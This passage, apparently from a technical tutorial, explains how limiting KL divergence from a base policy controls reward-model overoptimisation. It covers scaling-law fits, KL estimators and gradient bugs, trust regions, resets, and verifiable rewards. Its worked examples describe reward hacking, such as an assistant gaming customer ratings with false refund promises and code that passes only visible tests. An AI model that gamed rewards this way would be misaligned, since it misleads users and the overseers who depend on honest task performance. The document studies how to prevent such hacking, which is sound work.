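The controller makes different runs comparable, but it is slow. Since β changes by at most 2% per update, doubling it takes at least 35 updates. When the policy's divergence is below the target, the controller lowers β, which pushes the policy out to the target whether or not the extra divergence is useful.

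An adaptive controller can also react too late. *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Advantage-Induced Policy Alignment* (2023) reports runs of PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, with an adaptive controller whose KL coefficient β started at 0.05. The reward began to fall midway through training because the policy had moved so far that the KL term outweighed the reward. Without KL control, PPO reached a high reward at a much larger divergence.

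### How true reward changes with distance

The standard measurements come from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human judgments were too expensive at the scale they needed, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. They trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on this "gold" model's labels for pairs of answers. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

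The gold score first rose and then fell. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, two formulas fitted the gain over the base policy:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}=d\,(a-b\,d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}=d\,(a-b\ln d).$$

The values of a and b, which the paper writes as α and β, differ between the two formulas. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula from data up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats, and it predicted the scores well up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats. The formula for reinforcement learning probably fails close to the base policy, where its slope is infinite.

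Larger proxy models had a smaller b, so the gold score peaked at a larger KL and reached a higher value. Policy size mattered much less. A policy with 6 billion parameters started from a better level and so gained less than one with 1.2 billion, but both peaked at almost the same KL. Reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance, and going through the same comparisons four times didn't help.

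These curves average over many prompts, and results for a single prompt can look quite different. One prompt asked what is full of holes but still holds water. The best of 10 answers was a sponge, with a gold score of 0.48, while the best of 100 was a tornado, at −0.34. The best of 30,000 was a pothole, which the gold model scored higher than the sponge, at 0.55. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their design leaves out this kind of error, where the gold model's labels differ from what people want.

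Gao and colleagues used no KL penalty in most of their reinforcement learning runs. When they added one, the gold score still depended only on how far the policy had moved. A penalised run stopped moving at a point that an unpenalised run passed through, so the penalty had much the same effect on the gold score as stopping early. The penalty raised the proxy score at a given KL but did not measurably improve the gold score. Gao and colleagues warn that the result may be sensitive to the training settings. Even without the penalty, PPO slows the policy's movement away from the base policy by limiting how much it changes at each step.

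Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n to reach the same gold score, and more to over-optimise, so a budget that works for one method doesn't carry over to the other. The two methods look more alike when compared at the same proxy score, although reinforcement learning peaked at a higher gold score.

### Finding the peak of one curve

Suppose that best-of-n sampling has the made-up values a = 0.6 and b = 0.15. The slope of the curve is a − 2bd, so it peaks at d = a/(2b) = 2, which is a KL of 4 nats. The gain there is a²/(4b) = 0.6 standard deviations of the gold score. (The peak's position is a/(2b), although a caption in the paper gives this as the maximum score.) Combined with the formula for the KL of best-of-n, these values give the following curve.

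| n | KL (nats) | d | Gain in gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.38 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 0.54 |
| 147 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 0.60 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.57 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.40 |

Best-of-16 achieves 90% of the largest possible gain with about a ninth of the samples. The curve is symmetric in d, so budgets of 1 nat and 9 nats give the same gain of 0.45, but the larger budget is less safe. By the rare-event bound, the probability of a one-in-a-million event could rise to 9.5% with 1 nat and to 70% with 9 nats. When two budgets give about the same gain, the smaller one is therefore better.

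For reinforcement learning, the gain peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1), where it equals bd. With a = 0.6 and b = 0.3, the peak is at a divergence (d²) of 7.4 nats, with a gain of 0.82. If a better reward model lowers b to 0.25, the peak moves to 16.4 nats and the gain rises to 1.01. Because the peak is this sensitive to b, a budget borrowed from another project could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

Retraining the reward model on fresh labels during optimisation should also move the peak. If a and b stay the same and distances add up, splitting a total distance d into k rounds adds b d ln k to the gold score. In the example with b = 0.3, two rounds would raise the gain from 0.82 to 1.38. Gao and colleagues derived this result from their formula but didn't test it, and they expect it to fail when the rounds are very short.

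### What later measurements confirm

The rise and fall also appears without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) covers methods that train a policy directly on preference pairs, and uses win rates judged by GPT-4 in place of the gold score. The reinforcement learning formula fitted with half the error of a quadratic in KL, but a quadratic in d, the shape of the best-of-n formula, fitted about as well. These results therefore support measuring distance by the square root of KL more strongly than they support either formula.

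More recent work connects the budget to the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, treat the true rewards of possible answers as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. A dataset of M comparisons covers at most 2M answers, and the policy has no information about the rest. If a fraction p of all answers is relevant to a given prompt, and K is the KL budget, then

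$$\text{gain}\ \le\ \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1+2pM)\}} .$$

Once the budget K reaches about ln(pM), increasing it further can't be relied on to add anything. Ten times as many comparisons allow a budget only about 2.3 nats larger. With p = 1, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises the ceiling from 3.8σ to 5.2σ.

They tested this with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. For each dataset size from 600 to 300,000 comparisons, they found the best gold score over n up to 8,192 on 128 new prompts. With the smallest proxy, the square root of ln M explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, ln M explained 99.0%, the square root of M 80.3%, and M 57.1%. The pattern persisted when random noise changed a third of the labels.

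This is good evidence that more data brings slowly diminishing returns. It is weaker evidence for the budget rule, because the fits concern the height of the peak, not the KL at which it occurs. The proof that the bound is achievable uses the best possible estimate of the rewards given the comparisons. With that estimate as the proxy, the true reward levels off instead of falling, so the theory doesn't show how much harm a budget above ln(pM) would do. Aouad and colleagues also leave human preferences and actual policy training to future work.

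*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) plots gold scores against the KL values recorded during training but fits no law to them. Some of the recorded values are negative, which is impossible for a true KL divergence, and the original processing of the values could not be fully reconstructed. Anyone who sets a budget in nats should record exactly how the training code estimates the KL divergence.

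### Stopping on a bound

A designer who can limit how wrong the proxy is can use a stopping rule without measuring true reward during training. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) treat the proxy and the true reward as vectors with one entry for each action in each state. They ignore the parts of these vectors that don't affect how policies compare, and assume that the angle between the two is at most θ.

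Now suppose training moves the occupancy measure in a direction at angle φ from the proxy. The proxy reward rises at a rate proportional to cos φ. In the worst case the true reward lies a further θ away, at an angle of φ + θ from the direction of movement, and it falls if this exceeds 90 degrees. That happens when cos φ < sin θ. Training should therefore stop at the first policy π_i for which

$$\frac{\tilde J(\pi_{i+1})-\tilde J(\pi_i)}{\lVert\mu_{i+1}-\mu_i\rVert}\ <\ \sin\theta\,\lVert\tilde r\rVert ,$$

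where J̃ is the expected proxy return and μ the occupancy measure. If θ is 30 degrees, training stops once the proxy gain per unit of movement falls below half the steepest possible rate. (The paper's pseudocode has this inequality the wrong way round.) Laidlaw and colleagues derive a penalty of a similar form. They penalise the square root of the chi-squared divergence between the two policies' occupancy measures, with the coefficient σ√(1−r²), where σ is the proxy's standard deviation under the base policy and r its correlation with the true reward. Since r is the cosine of an angle, √(1−r²) is its sine.

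Karwowski and colleagues ran experiments in small simulated worlds, such as grids and trees, starting from a random policy. Without the rule, the true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments. The rule prevented every such fall, but it lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. It stops training as soon as any reward within the angle would fall, even though most of the others would still rise.

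The rule also depends on a good value of θ. Too large a value only makes training stop too soon, but if θ is smaller than the real angle, the policy may, in the worst case, do as badly as one trained without the rule. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating θ from expert judgments of the true reward. Estimating the occupancy measure from sampled runs can also take considerable resources and give noisy results.

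### Choosing n at sampling time

With best-of-n, the designer can change the strength of optimisation without retraining anything. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* derives how large n should be from two quantities. One is ε, the root-mean-square error of the proxy on the base policy's answers. The other is the coverage C, which is one plus the chi-squared divergence of some good policy from the base policy. With rewards between 0 and 1, and leaving out constants, best-of-n falls short of that good policy by at most about

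$$\frac{C\ln(1/\varepsilon)}{n}+\varepsilon\sqrt{n}.$$

As n grows, the left-hand term shrinks because a larger sample is more likely to contain a good answer, while the other term grows because the sample is also more likely to contain an answer that the proxy overrates. The sum is smallest near n = 440 when C = 10 and ε = 0.01, and near n = 250 if ε doubles. The missing constants make these numbers rough. The paper also proves that even the best n can leave a larger shortfall than necessary, because n controls both the amount of search and the strength of optimisation.

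The paper's algorithm for the chi-squared penalty avoids this. It draws n answers and finds the cut-off λ at which the average of the weight max(0, (r̃ − λ)/β) equals one. It then draws fresh answers and accepts each with a probability proportional to its weight. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, best-of-n accuracy rose and then fell as n increased, while the algorithm's accuracy kept improving or levelled off. *From Curiosity to Caution* finds the same rise and fall on GSM8K, but steady improvement with its penalty for uncertain rewards. The designer still has to choose β, and the best value depends on ε and C, which are usually unknown.

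*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* instead uses an algorithm called HedgeTune to find the setting with the highest true reward directly, from a set of answers collected once and given both proxy and true scores. For best-of-n, this needs no new sampling, because increasing n only gives more weight to the top-ranked answers. HedgeTune can also tune two softer methods. Soft best-of-n picks among n answers with probabilities proportional to e^{λr̃}, where a smaller λ makes the choice more random. Best-of-Poisson draws the number of samples at random, and comes very close to the optimal KL-penalised policy when proxy scores are uniformly distributed.

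The labelled set limits how well HedgeTune can set the budget. Under best-of-50, the weights on 500 labelled answers are so uneven that the estimate is only about as reliable as one from 20 equally weighted answers. If none of the 500 answers exploits a flaw in the rating, HedgeTune will find no peak.

The paper also states a theorem that the true reward has at most one turning point as n grows. This holds for best-of-n if the true reward rises and then falls with the proxy rank, but the theorem is stated for any bounded true reward, which is too general. Suppose answers are good if their proxy rank is between the 80th and 95th percentiles or in the top 0.01%, and worthless otherwise. The chance of a good answer is 15% at n = 1, 45% at n = 5, under 2% at n = 100 and almost 100% at n = 100,000. A designer who sees the true reward fall should still stop increasing n, since nothing in the results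 so far shows that it will recover.

Softer selection does not always help much. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tested soft best-of-n on models that control robots, with 75 candidate actions, 60 test cases and ten repetitions. The paper reports a modest benefit, and no single setting was best for both safe task completion and avoiding violations under every type of scoring error.

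### A procedure for setting the budget

These results suggest the following order of work.

1. Measure the proxy on the base policy's answers. Collect judgments from people who had no part in training the proxy, and record its correlation with them, the size of its errors and the worst cases. Also check the highest-rated answers from a much larger sample, because optimisation will favour them. For the support assistant, 500 random answers will probably include no gamed answer, but the 100 highest-rated out of 100,000 would almost all be gamed.
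2. Start with a small budget. Best-of-16 is a reasonable first test if the worst errors are tolerable, since it uses at most 1.84 nats and the gain is often well under way by then. For reinforcement learning, the proxy score that best-of-16 reaches is a better first stopping point than its KL.
3. Evaluate several budgets on held-out judgments. Even spacing in the square root of KL works well, for example 0.25, 1, 2.25 and 4 nats. Saved checkpoints from one training run may be enough, given that a KL penalty acted much like early stopping. With 1,000 comparisons against the base policy at each budget, win rates that differ by less than about 4.5 percentage points are hard to tell apart.
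4. Stop at the turn. Because the curve is flat near its peak, choose the smallest budget whose score is within the noise of the best one. Then confirm it on new judgments, since the highest of several noisy scores is usually too high.
5. Repeat the measurements after any change to the reward model, the base policy or the training method.

This procedure finds the budget with the best average, but a rare failure may barely change that average. Deliberately over-optimising a test copy in isolation and reading its output can reveal such failures. At 5 nats the support assistant games the rating 78% of the time, so a handful of replies would reveal a problem that 500 replies from the base policy probably wouldn't. However, this test only reveals failures that the proxy rewards.

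For failures that still don't appear, the designer has to work from an upper limit on their base probability. After 500 checks without a failure, that limit is about 0.6%. Keeping the probability of such a failure below 2% would require a KL budget of only 0.01 nats, too little for any useful improvement. Capping the largest probability ratio at 3.3 gives the same guarantee and allows up to 1.2 nats of KL.

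If even one failure in a thousand would be too many, 500 checks without a failure are too few to justify any budget, even zero. Gao and colleagues note that a tiny but well-aimed change can substantially alter a policy's behaviour within a small KL budget. It is safer to take the action away from the policy, for example by having a member of staff approve every refund before the assistant can promise it.

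## Training within the budget

To enforce a divergence budget, the training code has to measure the divergence and push the policy back towards the trusted policy when it moves too far. Both are easy to get wrong with a language model. The exact KL divergence is a sum over every possible text, so the code has to estimate it from texts the policy has just generated.

### Estimating the divergence from samples

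Suppose the code draws an outcome x from the trained policy π, and let w = π₀(x)/π(x), the inverse of the probability ratio. Schulman (2020), in *Approximating KL Divergence*, compares three estimates of the KL divergence:

$$k_1=-\ln w,\qquad k_2=\tfrac12(\ln w)^2,\qquad k_3=w-1-\ln w .$$

The first, k1, is the log ratio from the definition of KL, so its average is exactly the KL, but it is negative whenever the base policy gives x a higher probability than the trained policy does. k2 is never negative and varies less, but its average differs slightly from the KL. k3 adds w − 1 to k1. Under the trained policy w averages one, so the added term averages zero and k3 has the same average as k1. It is also never negative, because ln w is at most w − 1.

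This is easy to check with two outcomes. Suppose the base policy gives the standard answer 80% of the time and the careful answer 20%, and the trained policy gives each half the time. The true divergence is 0.5 ln(0.5/0.8) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.2) = 0.223 nats.

| Estimate | Standard answer (w = 1.6) | Careful answer (w = 0.4) | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | −0.470 | 0.916 | 0.223 | 0.693 |
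| k2 | 0.110 | 0.420 | 0.265 | 0.155 |
| k3 | 0.130 | 0.316 | 0.223 | 0.093 |

Schulman tested the estimates on two normal distributions. At a true divergence of 0.005 nats, the standard deviation of k1 was 20 times the true value, compared with 1.42 times for k2 and k3. Reaching a standard error of 10% would therefore take about 40,000 samples with k1 but only about 200 with k3. At 0.5 nats, k2 overestimated the divergence by 25%, and k1 was only slightly noisier than k3.

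When the policy is farther from the base policy, k1 can be more precise than k3. At β = 0.3, the support assistant is 5.06 nats from its base policy, and the standard deviation is 3.9 for k3 and 3.0 for k1. The standard answer has become 28 times rarer, so w is very large when it does appear.

All these estimates assume that the policy being measured generated the text. According to PyTorch's documentation page *torchrl.objectives.llm.k3 kl token estimate*, the average of k3 on text from any other source is still a non-negative divergence, but it no longer estimates KL in either direction.

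Computing part of the sum exactly can reduce the noise in the divergence estimate. *Better Estimation of the Kullback–Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* proposes a Rao–Blackwellised estimator, which replaces part of a random estimate with its exact average. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) adds up the exact contributions of a chosen set of k tokens at each position and samples a correction for the rest. The paper proves that the estimated value and gradient are both correct on average at each position.

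### The right value but the wrong gradient

The penalty can go in the reward or in the loss, which is the quantity that training is meant to minimise. In the reward, the code subtracts β times the estimate from each text's score and treats the result as a fixed number. In the loss, the code adds β times the estimate and differentiates it.

These have different effects, because changing the policy changes the average estimate in two ways. It changes the estimate for each text, and it changes how often each text appears. For any estimate k,

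$$\nabla\,\mathbb{E}_\pi[k]=\mathbb{E}_\pi[\nabla k]+\mathbb{E}_\pi[k\,\nabla\ln\pi].$$

A penalty in the loss gives only the first term, and a penalty in the reward gives only the second. With k1 the first term is zero, because the average of ∇ln π is the gradient of the total probability, which is always one. So k1 works in the reward but has no average effect in the loss. With k2 the first term equals the true KL gradient, even though k2 is a biased estimate of the KL.

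Putting k3 in the loss gives the gradient of KL(π₀‖π), the divergence in the opposite direction. Putting it in the reward gives the gradient of KL(π‖π₀) minus the gradient of KL(π₀‖π), and the two nearly cancel when the policies are close. The next table shows the gradients for the two-answer example, with respect to the log odds of the careful answer. A positive gradient means the penalty pushes the policy back towards the base policy's 20%.

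| Penalty | Careful answer at 50% | Careful answer at 90% |
|---|---|---|
| True KL gradient | 0.347 | 0.323 |
| k1 in the reward | 0.347 | 0.323 |
| k1 in the loss | 0 | 0 |
| k2 in the loss | 0.347 | 0.323 |
| k3 in the loss | 0.300 | 0.700 |
| k3 in the reward | 0.047 | −0.377 |

Once the policy gives the careful answer more than about 66% of the time, including k3 in the reward pushes it away from the base policy. At 90%, w is 8 for the standard answer, so k3 penalises that answer heavily and training makes it even rarer.

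The reversed divergence gives almost no protection against rare bad outcomes, although it looks harmless in this table. KL(π₀‖π) is large when the trained policy stops doing what the base policy does, but new behaviour barely increases it. An optimiser can scale down the probability of every existing answer by a factor of 1 − q and give probability q to something the base policy never does, and the divergence is only −ln(1 − q). With a budget of 1 nat, q can reach 63%. In the usual direction, the same budget limits an event that has a one-in-a-million chance under the base policy to 9.5%, and rules out anything the base policy never does.

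Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, give the best policy under the reversed penalty:

$$\pi(x)=\frac{\beta\,\pi_0(x)}{\lambda-\tilde r(x)},$$

where λ makes the probabilities sum to one. For the assistant at β = 1, λ is just above 3, the gamed answer's rating, so the policy games the rating 63% of the time and its true reward is −6.2. The correct penalty at the same β has it gaming the rating 1.5% of the time, with a true reward of 0.25.

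### Longer texts

For a text of many tokens, the KL divergence is the expected sum of the divergences at each token. Code often differentiates each token's divergence separately and adds up the results. Tang and Munos show that this leaves out part of the gradient, because an early token also affects which contexts arise later. If one opening phrase leads to replies in which the trained policy differs greatly from the base policy, the full gradient makes that opening less likely, an effect that the separate token gradients leave out.

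To include it, the code multiplies the gradient of each token's log probability by the sum of log ratios from that token to the end of the text:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big(\sum_{s=t}^{T}\ln\frac{\pi(y_s\mid y_{<s})}{\pi_0(y_s\mid y_{<s})}\Big)\nabla\ln\pi(y_t\mid y_{<t}).$$

Here y_t is the token at position t and y_{<t} is the text before it. Earlier log ratios can be left out because token t can't affect them.

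### How much the mistake matters in practice

k3 in the loss is a common choice. It is part of GRPO, a popular algorithm that scores each answer relative to other answers to the same prompt. Tang and Munos regard it as a bug. They first tested the gradients on a problem with 100 actions, using four samples per update. When the only aim was to reduce the divergence, k1 in the loss let it grow, since the updates were pure noise, and k3 in the loss reduced it more slowly than the correct gradient did. When they added a reward, more samples brought the correct method closer to the intended policy, but k3 levelled off farther away.

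They then trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model on 7,500 maths problems. At β = 0.001, k3 in the loss and the correct token gradient gave similar reward at the same KL, probably because the two directions of KL are almost equal close to the base policy. In a second test, they trained the 8-billion-parameter model to imitate a 70-billion-parameter one, with the two policies much farther apart at the start. The correct token gradient steadily reduced the divergence, while k3 reduced it only slightly. Gradients for the whole text reduced it fastest.

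Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, tested k1 and k3 in both the reward and the loss. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the same kind of maths problems, with β at 0.05, 0.1, 0.3 and 1. With k3 in the reward, training collapsed partly or completely at every β. With k1 in the loss, Llama's training was unstable at three of the four values. The stable runs performed like runs with no penalty, as the theory predicts.

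The other two choices were stable, and k1 in the reward gave better final models than k3 in the loss. At β = 0.05, its average relative advantage was:

| Model | Maths tests | College science tests |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6.2% | 19.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 15.9% | 3.7% |

Shah and colleagues recommend putting k1 in the reward by default, and list the settings for three training libraries. Putting the same estimate in both the reward and the loss also gives a correct gradient. In a shorter test with Qwen, doing this with either k1 or k3 beat putting k3 in the loss alone.

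Their comparison uses the same β for both methods, which can still leave them at different distances from the base policy. Since a larger β generally lowered performance, part of the advantage may come from a weaker effective penalty. They also measured the reversed divergence and the randomness of the policies, and neither explained the difference. The reward was a check of the final answer, so the experiments measure accuracy and stability and don't test whether a correct gradient prevents reward hacking. The case that it does rests on the mathematics above, which is stronger than the experimental evidence.

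A penalty can be useful even when none of the gradients is correct. To save time, large training runs often learn from text generated by slightly older versions of the policy. In such runs, Shah and colleagues found that k1 in the reward and k3 in the loss both stabilised training that was unstable without a penalty.

### The distance from the previous policy

Besides limiting the distance from the base policy, many algorithms limit how far the policy moves in one update, to keep learning stable. *Elucidating the Design Space of Regression-Based Diffusion Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Zhao and Zhao, 2026) describes the aim as raising the reward without moving so far that the latest batch of data stops being informative. Likewise, *Safe Policy Iteration* notes that value estimates for one policy are a good guide to another only if the two reach similar states.

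The theory begins with a result called the performance-difference lemma, which Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015), in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, take from Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*. Let V_π(s) be the expected return from state s under policy π. The advantage A_π(s,a) is the change in expected return if the agent takes action a first and follows π afterwards. For any new policy π′,

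$$J(\pi')-J(\pi)=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_s\mu_{\pi'}(s)\sum_a\pi'(a\mid s)\,A_\pi(s,a),$$

where J is the expected return and μ is the share of discounted time in each state.

To prove it, we follow a run of the new policy. At step t, the advantage is on average the reward plus γV_π(s_{t+1}) minus V_π(s_t). When we multiply these terms by γᵗ and add them up, the V terms from neighbouring steps cancel, and only the first is left. The sum is therefore the new policy's return minus the old policy's value at the starting state.

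It is difficult to estimate μ_{π′} because it depends on the states the new policy visits, and the data come from the old policy. The insulin pump's data, for example, cover only the glucose levels that patients have reached so far. Training algorithms therefore use the old policy's μ_π instead and limit the size of the update to keep the error small.

Let α be the largest total variation between the two policies in any state, and ε the largest advantage in absolute value. *Muesli* (2021) derives the error in two steps. The shares of time in all states change by at most 2αγ/(1−γ) in total. In any one state, the new policy's expected advantage is at most 2αε, because the old policy's is zero. Multiplying these together, with the factor 1/(1−γ) from the lemma, gives the bound that Schulman and colleagues proved:

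$$J(\pi')-J(\pi)\ \ge\ \text{estimated gain}-\frac{4\,\varepsilon\,\gamma\,\alpha^2}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

With γ = 0.99, ε = 1 and α = 0.01, the correction is 4 × 0.99 × 0.0001/0.0001 = 3.96. The estimated gain at this α is at most 2αε/(1−γ) = 2, so the bound cannot guarantee an improvement. It can guarantee one only when α is below about 0.005, and the largest guaranteed gain is about 0.25, at α = 0.0025.

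### From the theorem to working algorithms

Kakade and Langford's own method, conservative policy iteration, mixes a small share α of an improved policy into the old one. Its correction is half as large for the same α and ε. But Schulman and colleagues consider such mixtures unwieldy in practice, and *Monotone and Conservative Policy Iteration* (2025) says no version yet keeps the guarantee at each step when values are approximated, as they are with neural networks.

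Schulman and colleagues extended the bound to all stochastic policies and replaced α² with the largest KL divergence in any state. The resulting penalty is 4εγ/(1−γ)² per nat, which is 39,600 in the example. They note that using this penalty would make the policy updates very small. Their practical algorithm, trust-region policy optimisation, instead caps the KL divergence averaged over the states that the old policy visits.

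This gives up the guarantee of improvement. *Easy Monotonic Policy Iteration* (2016) derives a bound on how much worse the new policy can be, proportional to the square root of the cap. With a cap of 0.01 nats and γ = 0.99, the bound is about 1,400 times the new policy's largest expected advantage in any state, too loose to be useful. Even so, the algorithm usually improved from step to step on simulated walking and swimming and on Atari games. The bound explains why small steps help, but the evidence that practical step sizes are safe is experimental. *Generalized Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) still starts from this bound when discussing language models.

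PPO, which Schulman and others introduced in 2017, replaces the cap with clipping. Let ρ be the new probability of an action divided by its probability under the policy that collected the data. For each action, PPO maximises

$$\min\big(\rho A,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho,\,1-c,\,1+c)\,A\big),$$

typically with c = 0.2. If the advantage A is positive, the objective stops rising once the action is 1.2 times as likely as before. If A is negative, it stops rising once the action is 0.8 times as likely. This removes the incentive to go farther but doesn't forbid it, since all actions share the same network and an update for one can push another past the limit.

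Both methods also measure improvement by the proxy reward. If the proxy is wrong, the guaranteed steady improvement may move the policy toward reward hacking.

### How small steps add up

Each new batch of data comes from the latest policy, so the limit on the next update is measured from that policy. With the probability ratio clipped at 1.2, an action can become 1.2 times as likely with every batch. The assistant's gamed answer could go from a probability of one in a thousand to near certainty in 38 batches without ever exceeding the clipping range.

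The same problem occurs with KL divergence, and the divergence from the starting policy grows faster than the number of steps. Suppose a policy chooses a number from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Moving the mean by m gives a divergence of m²/2 nats, so a step of 0.01 nats moves it by 0.141. After 100 such steps in one direction, the mean has moved by 14.1 and the policy is 100 nats from where it started, although the individual steps add up to only 1 nat. The starting policy has about a one-in-a-million chance of choosing a number above 4.75, but by step 34 the policy does so more than half the time.

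An optimiser exploiting a flaw in the reward keeps moving in the same direction, so its divergence can exceed the 1 nat expected if the steps went in random directions. A designer who wants both stable learning and closeness to trusted behaviour therefore needs to limit both the size of each step and the total divergence from the original base policy, and should record that total.

### Moving base policies

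Some methods replace the base policy during training, either by periodically resetting it to the current policy or by using a running average of recent policies, as in *EMA Policy Gradient*. This lets the policy keep learning when a fixed penalty would limit its progress. Shah and colleagues mention earlier work in which regular resets closed the performance gap between training with and without a penalty.

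With resets, the budget no longer limits the total distance. Each round of KL-penalised training multiplies the probabilities by e^{r̃/β}, so if every round reaches its optimum, k rounds at β end at the same policy as one round at β/k. The next table shows four rounds for the assistant at β = 2, with a reset after each.

| Round | KL from this round's base policy | KL from the original base policy | True reward |
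|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.04 | 0.13 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.06 | 0.40 | −0.005 |
| 4 | 0.10 | 1.02 | −0.96 |

Each round moves the policy by at most 0.1 nats, but by the fourth round it games the rating 15% of the time. Using a running average of the policy as the reference has a similar effect. The average follows the policy, so it limits how fast the policy drifts but not how far.

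Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation*, describe this drift in image generators and warn that a moving reference can amplify reward hacking if it follows the model too closely. Their method keeps a moving reference for learning and adds a separate KL penalty towards the original pre-trained model.

In Li and colleagues' image-generation experiments, a frozen anchor had no safe setting, however small the updates. This seems to be the opposite result, but their anchor is the model from which each update starts its correction, so it is part of the limit on single updates. Their finding supports letting that anchor move and isn't evidence against a fixed penalty for trust.

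### A hard total budget

Penalties and controllers influence the divergence but don't guarantee a limit. To guarantee one, as in Cohen and colleagues' experiment with the silent teacher, the designer can build the limit into how the policy produces text.

1. At each token, run both the trained network and the base policy, and compute the exact KL divergence between their next-token probabilities.
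2. If the divergence exceeds what is left of the budget, blend the trained probabilities with the base policy's until it fits.
3. Sample a token from the result and deduct that step's divergence from the budget.
4. When nothing is left, copy the base policy for the rest of the episode.

The divergence of a whole text is the expected sum of the divergences at each token, so it can't exceed the budget, whatever the optimiser does. The limit also holds for each prompt separately, whereas a controller targets only the average across prompts. The drawback is that the base policy must run alongside the trained one, in use as well as in training.

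A similar design can cap the probability ratio. At each token, the code blends the two policies so that no token's log ratio exceeds the remaining budget, then subtracts the sampled token's log ratio from that budget. With a budget of ln 5 (about 1.61), no complete reply can be more than five times as likely as under the base policy, which is the same cap as the 0.2-quantiliser's.

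## What staying near the base model has done in language and image models

In experiments from 2025 and 2026, limiting divergence from the base model had mixed results. A KL penalty preserved image quality in image generators, but the models learned less of the task. Some researchers have dropped the penalty when training language models whose answers a program checks. The penalty would not have stopped every kind of hack in that setting, because it does not distinguish a hack from an honest solution that earns the same reward.

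### Why some recipes dropped the penalty

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program checks each answer and usually gives a reward of 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. The dominant algorithm for this, GRPO, includes a KL penalty in its standard form. DeepSeek used GRPO to train its reasoning model R1. Dymetman cites *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu and colleagues, 2025) and *DAPO* (Yu and colleagues, 2025), which advocate dropping the penalty on the grounds that it is too conservative for long chains of reasoning.

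One of the original reasons for the penalty is also weaker here. A learned reward model becomes unreliable on unfamiliar text, but a program that compares a final answer with the correct one does not. Automatic checks can still be wrong. *Wrong the Same Way* (Li, Pandey and Chen, 2026) mentions test suites that accept programs which pass only the visible tests, and checkers that reward a correct final answer reached by invalid reasoning.

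Researchers disagree about how much harm such errors do. Li and colleagues cite Plesner and colleagues (2026), who found that with noise of up to 20% in the checker, validation reward stayed within one point of the level reached with a clean checker. They also cite Khalifa and colleagues (2026), who found that RL amplified hacking when only about 1% of the earlier training examples demonstrated it. These studies differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of dropping the penalty.

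### When a hack scores the same as a solution

Under the best KL-penalised policy, two answers to a prompt that earn the same reward have the same probability ratio as in the base policy, whatever the value of β. Li and colleagues describe training at this optimum as a filter that moves probability from rejected answers to accepted ones without changing the relative proportions of the accepted answers to each prompt.

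Whether this is good or bad depends on the base policy. Suppose customers gave the support assistant's false promise a rating of 1, the same as the careful answer. The base policy gives 199 careful answers for every false promise, and a KL-penalised policy would keep that ratio. As β approaches zero, it would give the careful answer 99.5% of the time and earn a true reward of 0.945, the same as the 0.2-quantiliser.

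Suppose that on a hard programming task, the base model writes a correct program one time in 1,000 and a hack that only recognises the visible tests one time in 100. If both pass, the policy writes ten hacks for every correct program at every β. As β approaches zero, it hacks 91% of the time. A larger β makes hacks rarer, but makes correct programs rarer by the same factor. Best-of-n sampling and quantilisers have the same weakness if they break ties at random.

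The filter can also make hacking appear to grow when the results from all prompts are pooled. For example, suppose an easy prompt gets 79% correct answers and 1% hacks, and a hard one gets 1% of each. Before training, hacks make up 2.4% of all accepted answers. If training leads to every answer being accepted, the hard prompt contributes as many accepted answers as the easy one, and the share of hacks rises to 26% even if the ratio of hacks to correct answers on each prompt stays the same. Users do see more hacks in this case. To separate this effect from a change within prompts, Li and colleagues measure the hack fraction, the share of accepted answers that are wrong, for each prompt and average the results.

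### What changes when prompts share parameters

The filter result assumes that training reaches the exact optimum for each prompt. A real network uses the same weights for every prompt, so an update for one prompt also changes its answers to other prompts.

Li and colleagues studied this with a network of about 100,000 parameters that multiplies single-digit numbers. There are 64 prompts and 100 possible answers, so they could calculate every probability exactly. For each prompt, the checker accepts the correct answer and one wrong answer. In some runs each prompt has its own accepted wrong answer, and in others all 64 share the same one. The checker makes the same number of errors in both cases.

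The training algorithm compares each answer's reward with the average reward for its prompt, which is the pass rate V. On a prompt that accepts the wrong answer, its reward is 1 − V above average. On a prompt that rejects it, its reward is V below average. Suppose a fraction u of the prompts accept the wrong answer, the model is equally likely to give it on all of them, and all prompts influence each other equally. The overall push on the wrong answer is then proportional to

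$$u(1-V)-(1-u)V=u-V .$$

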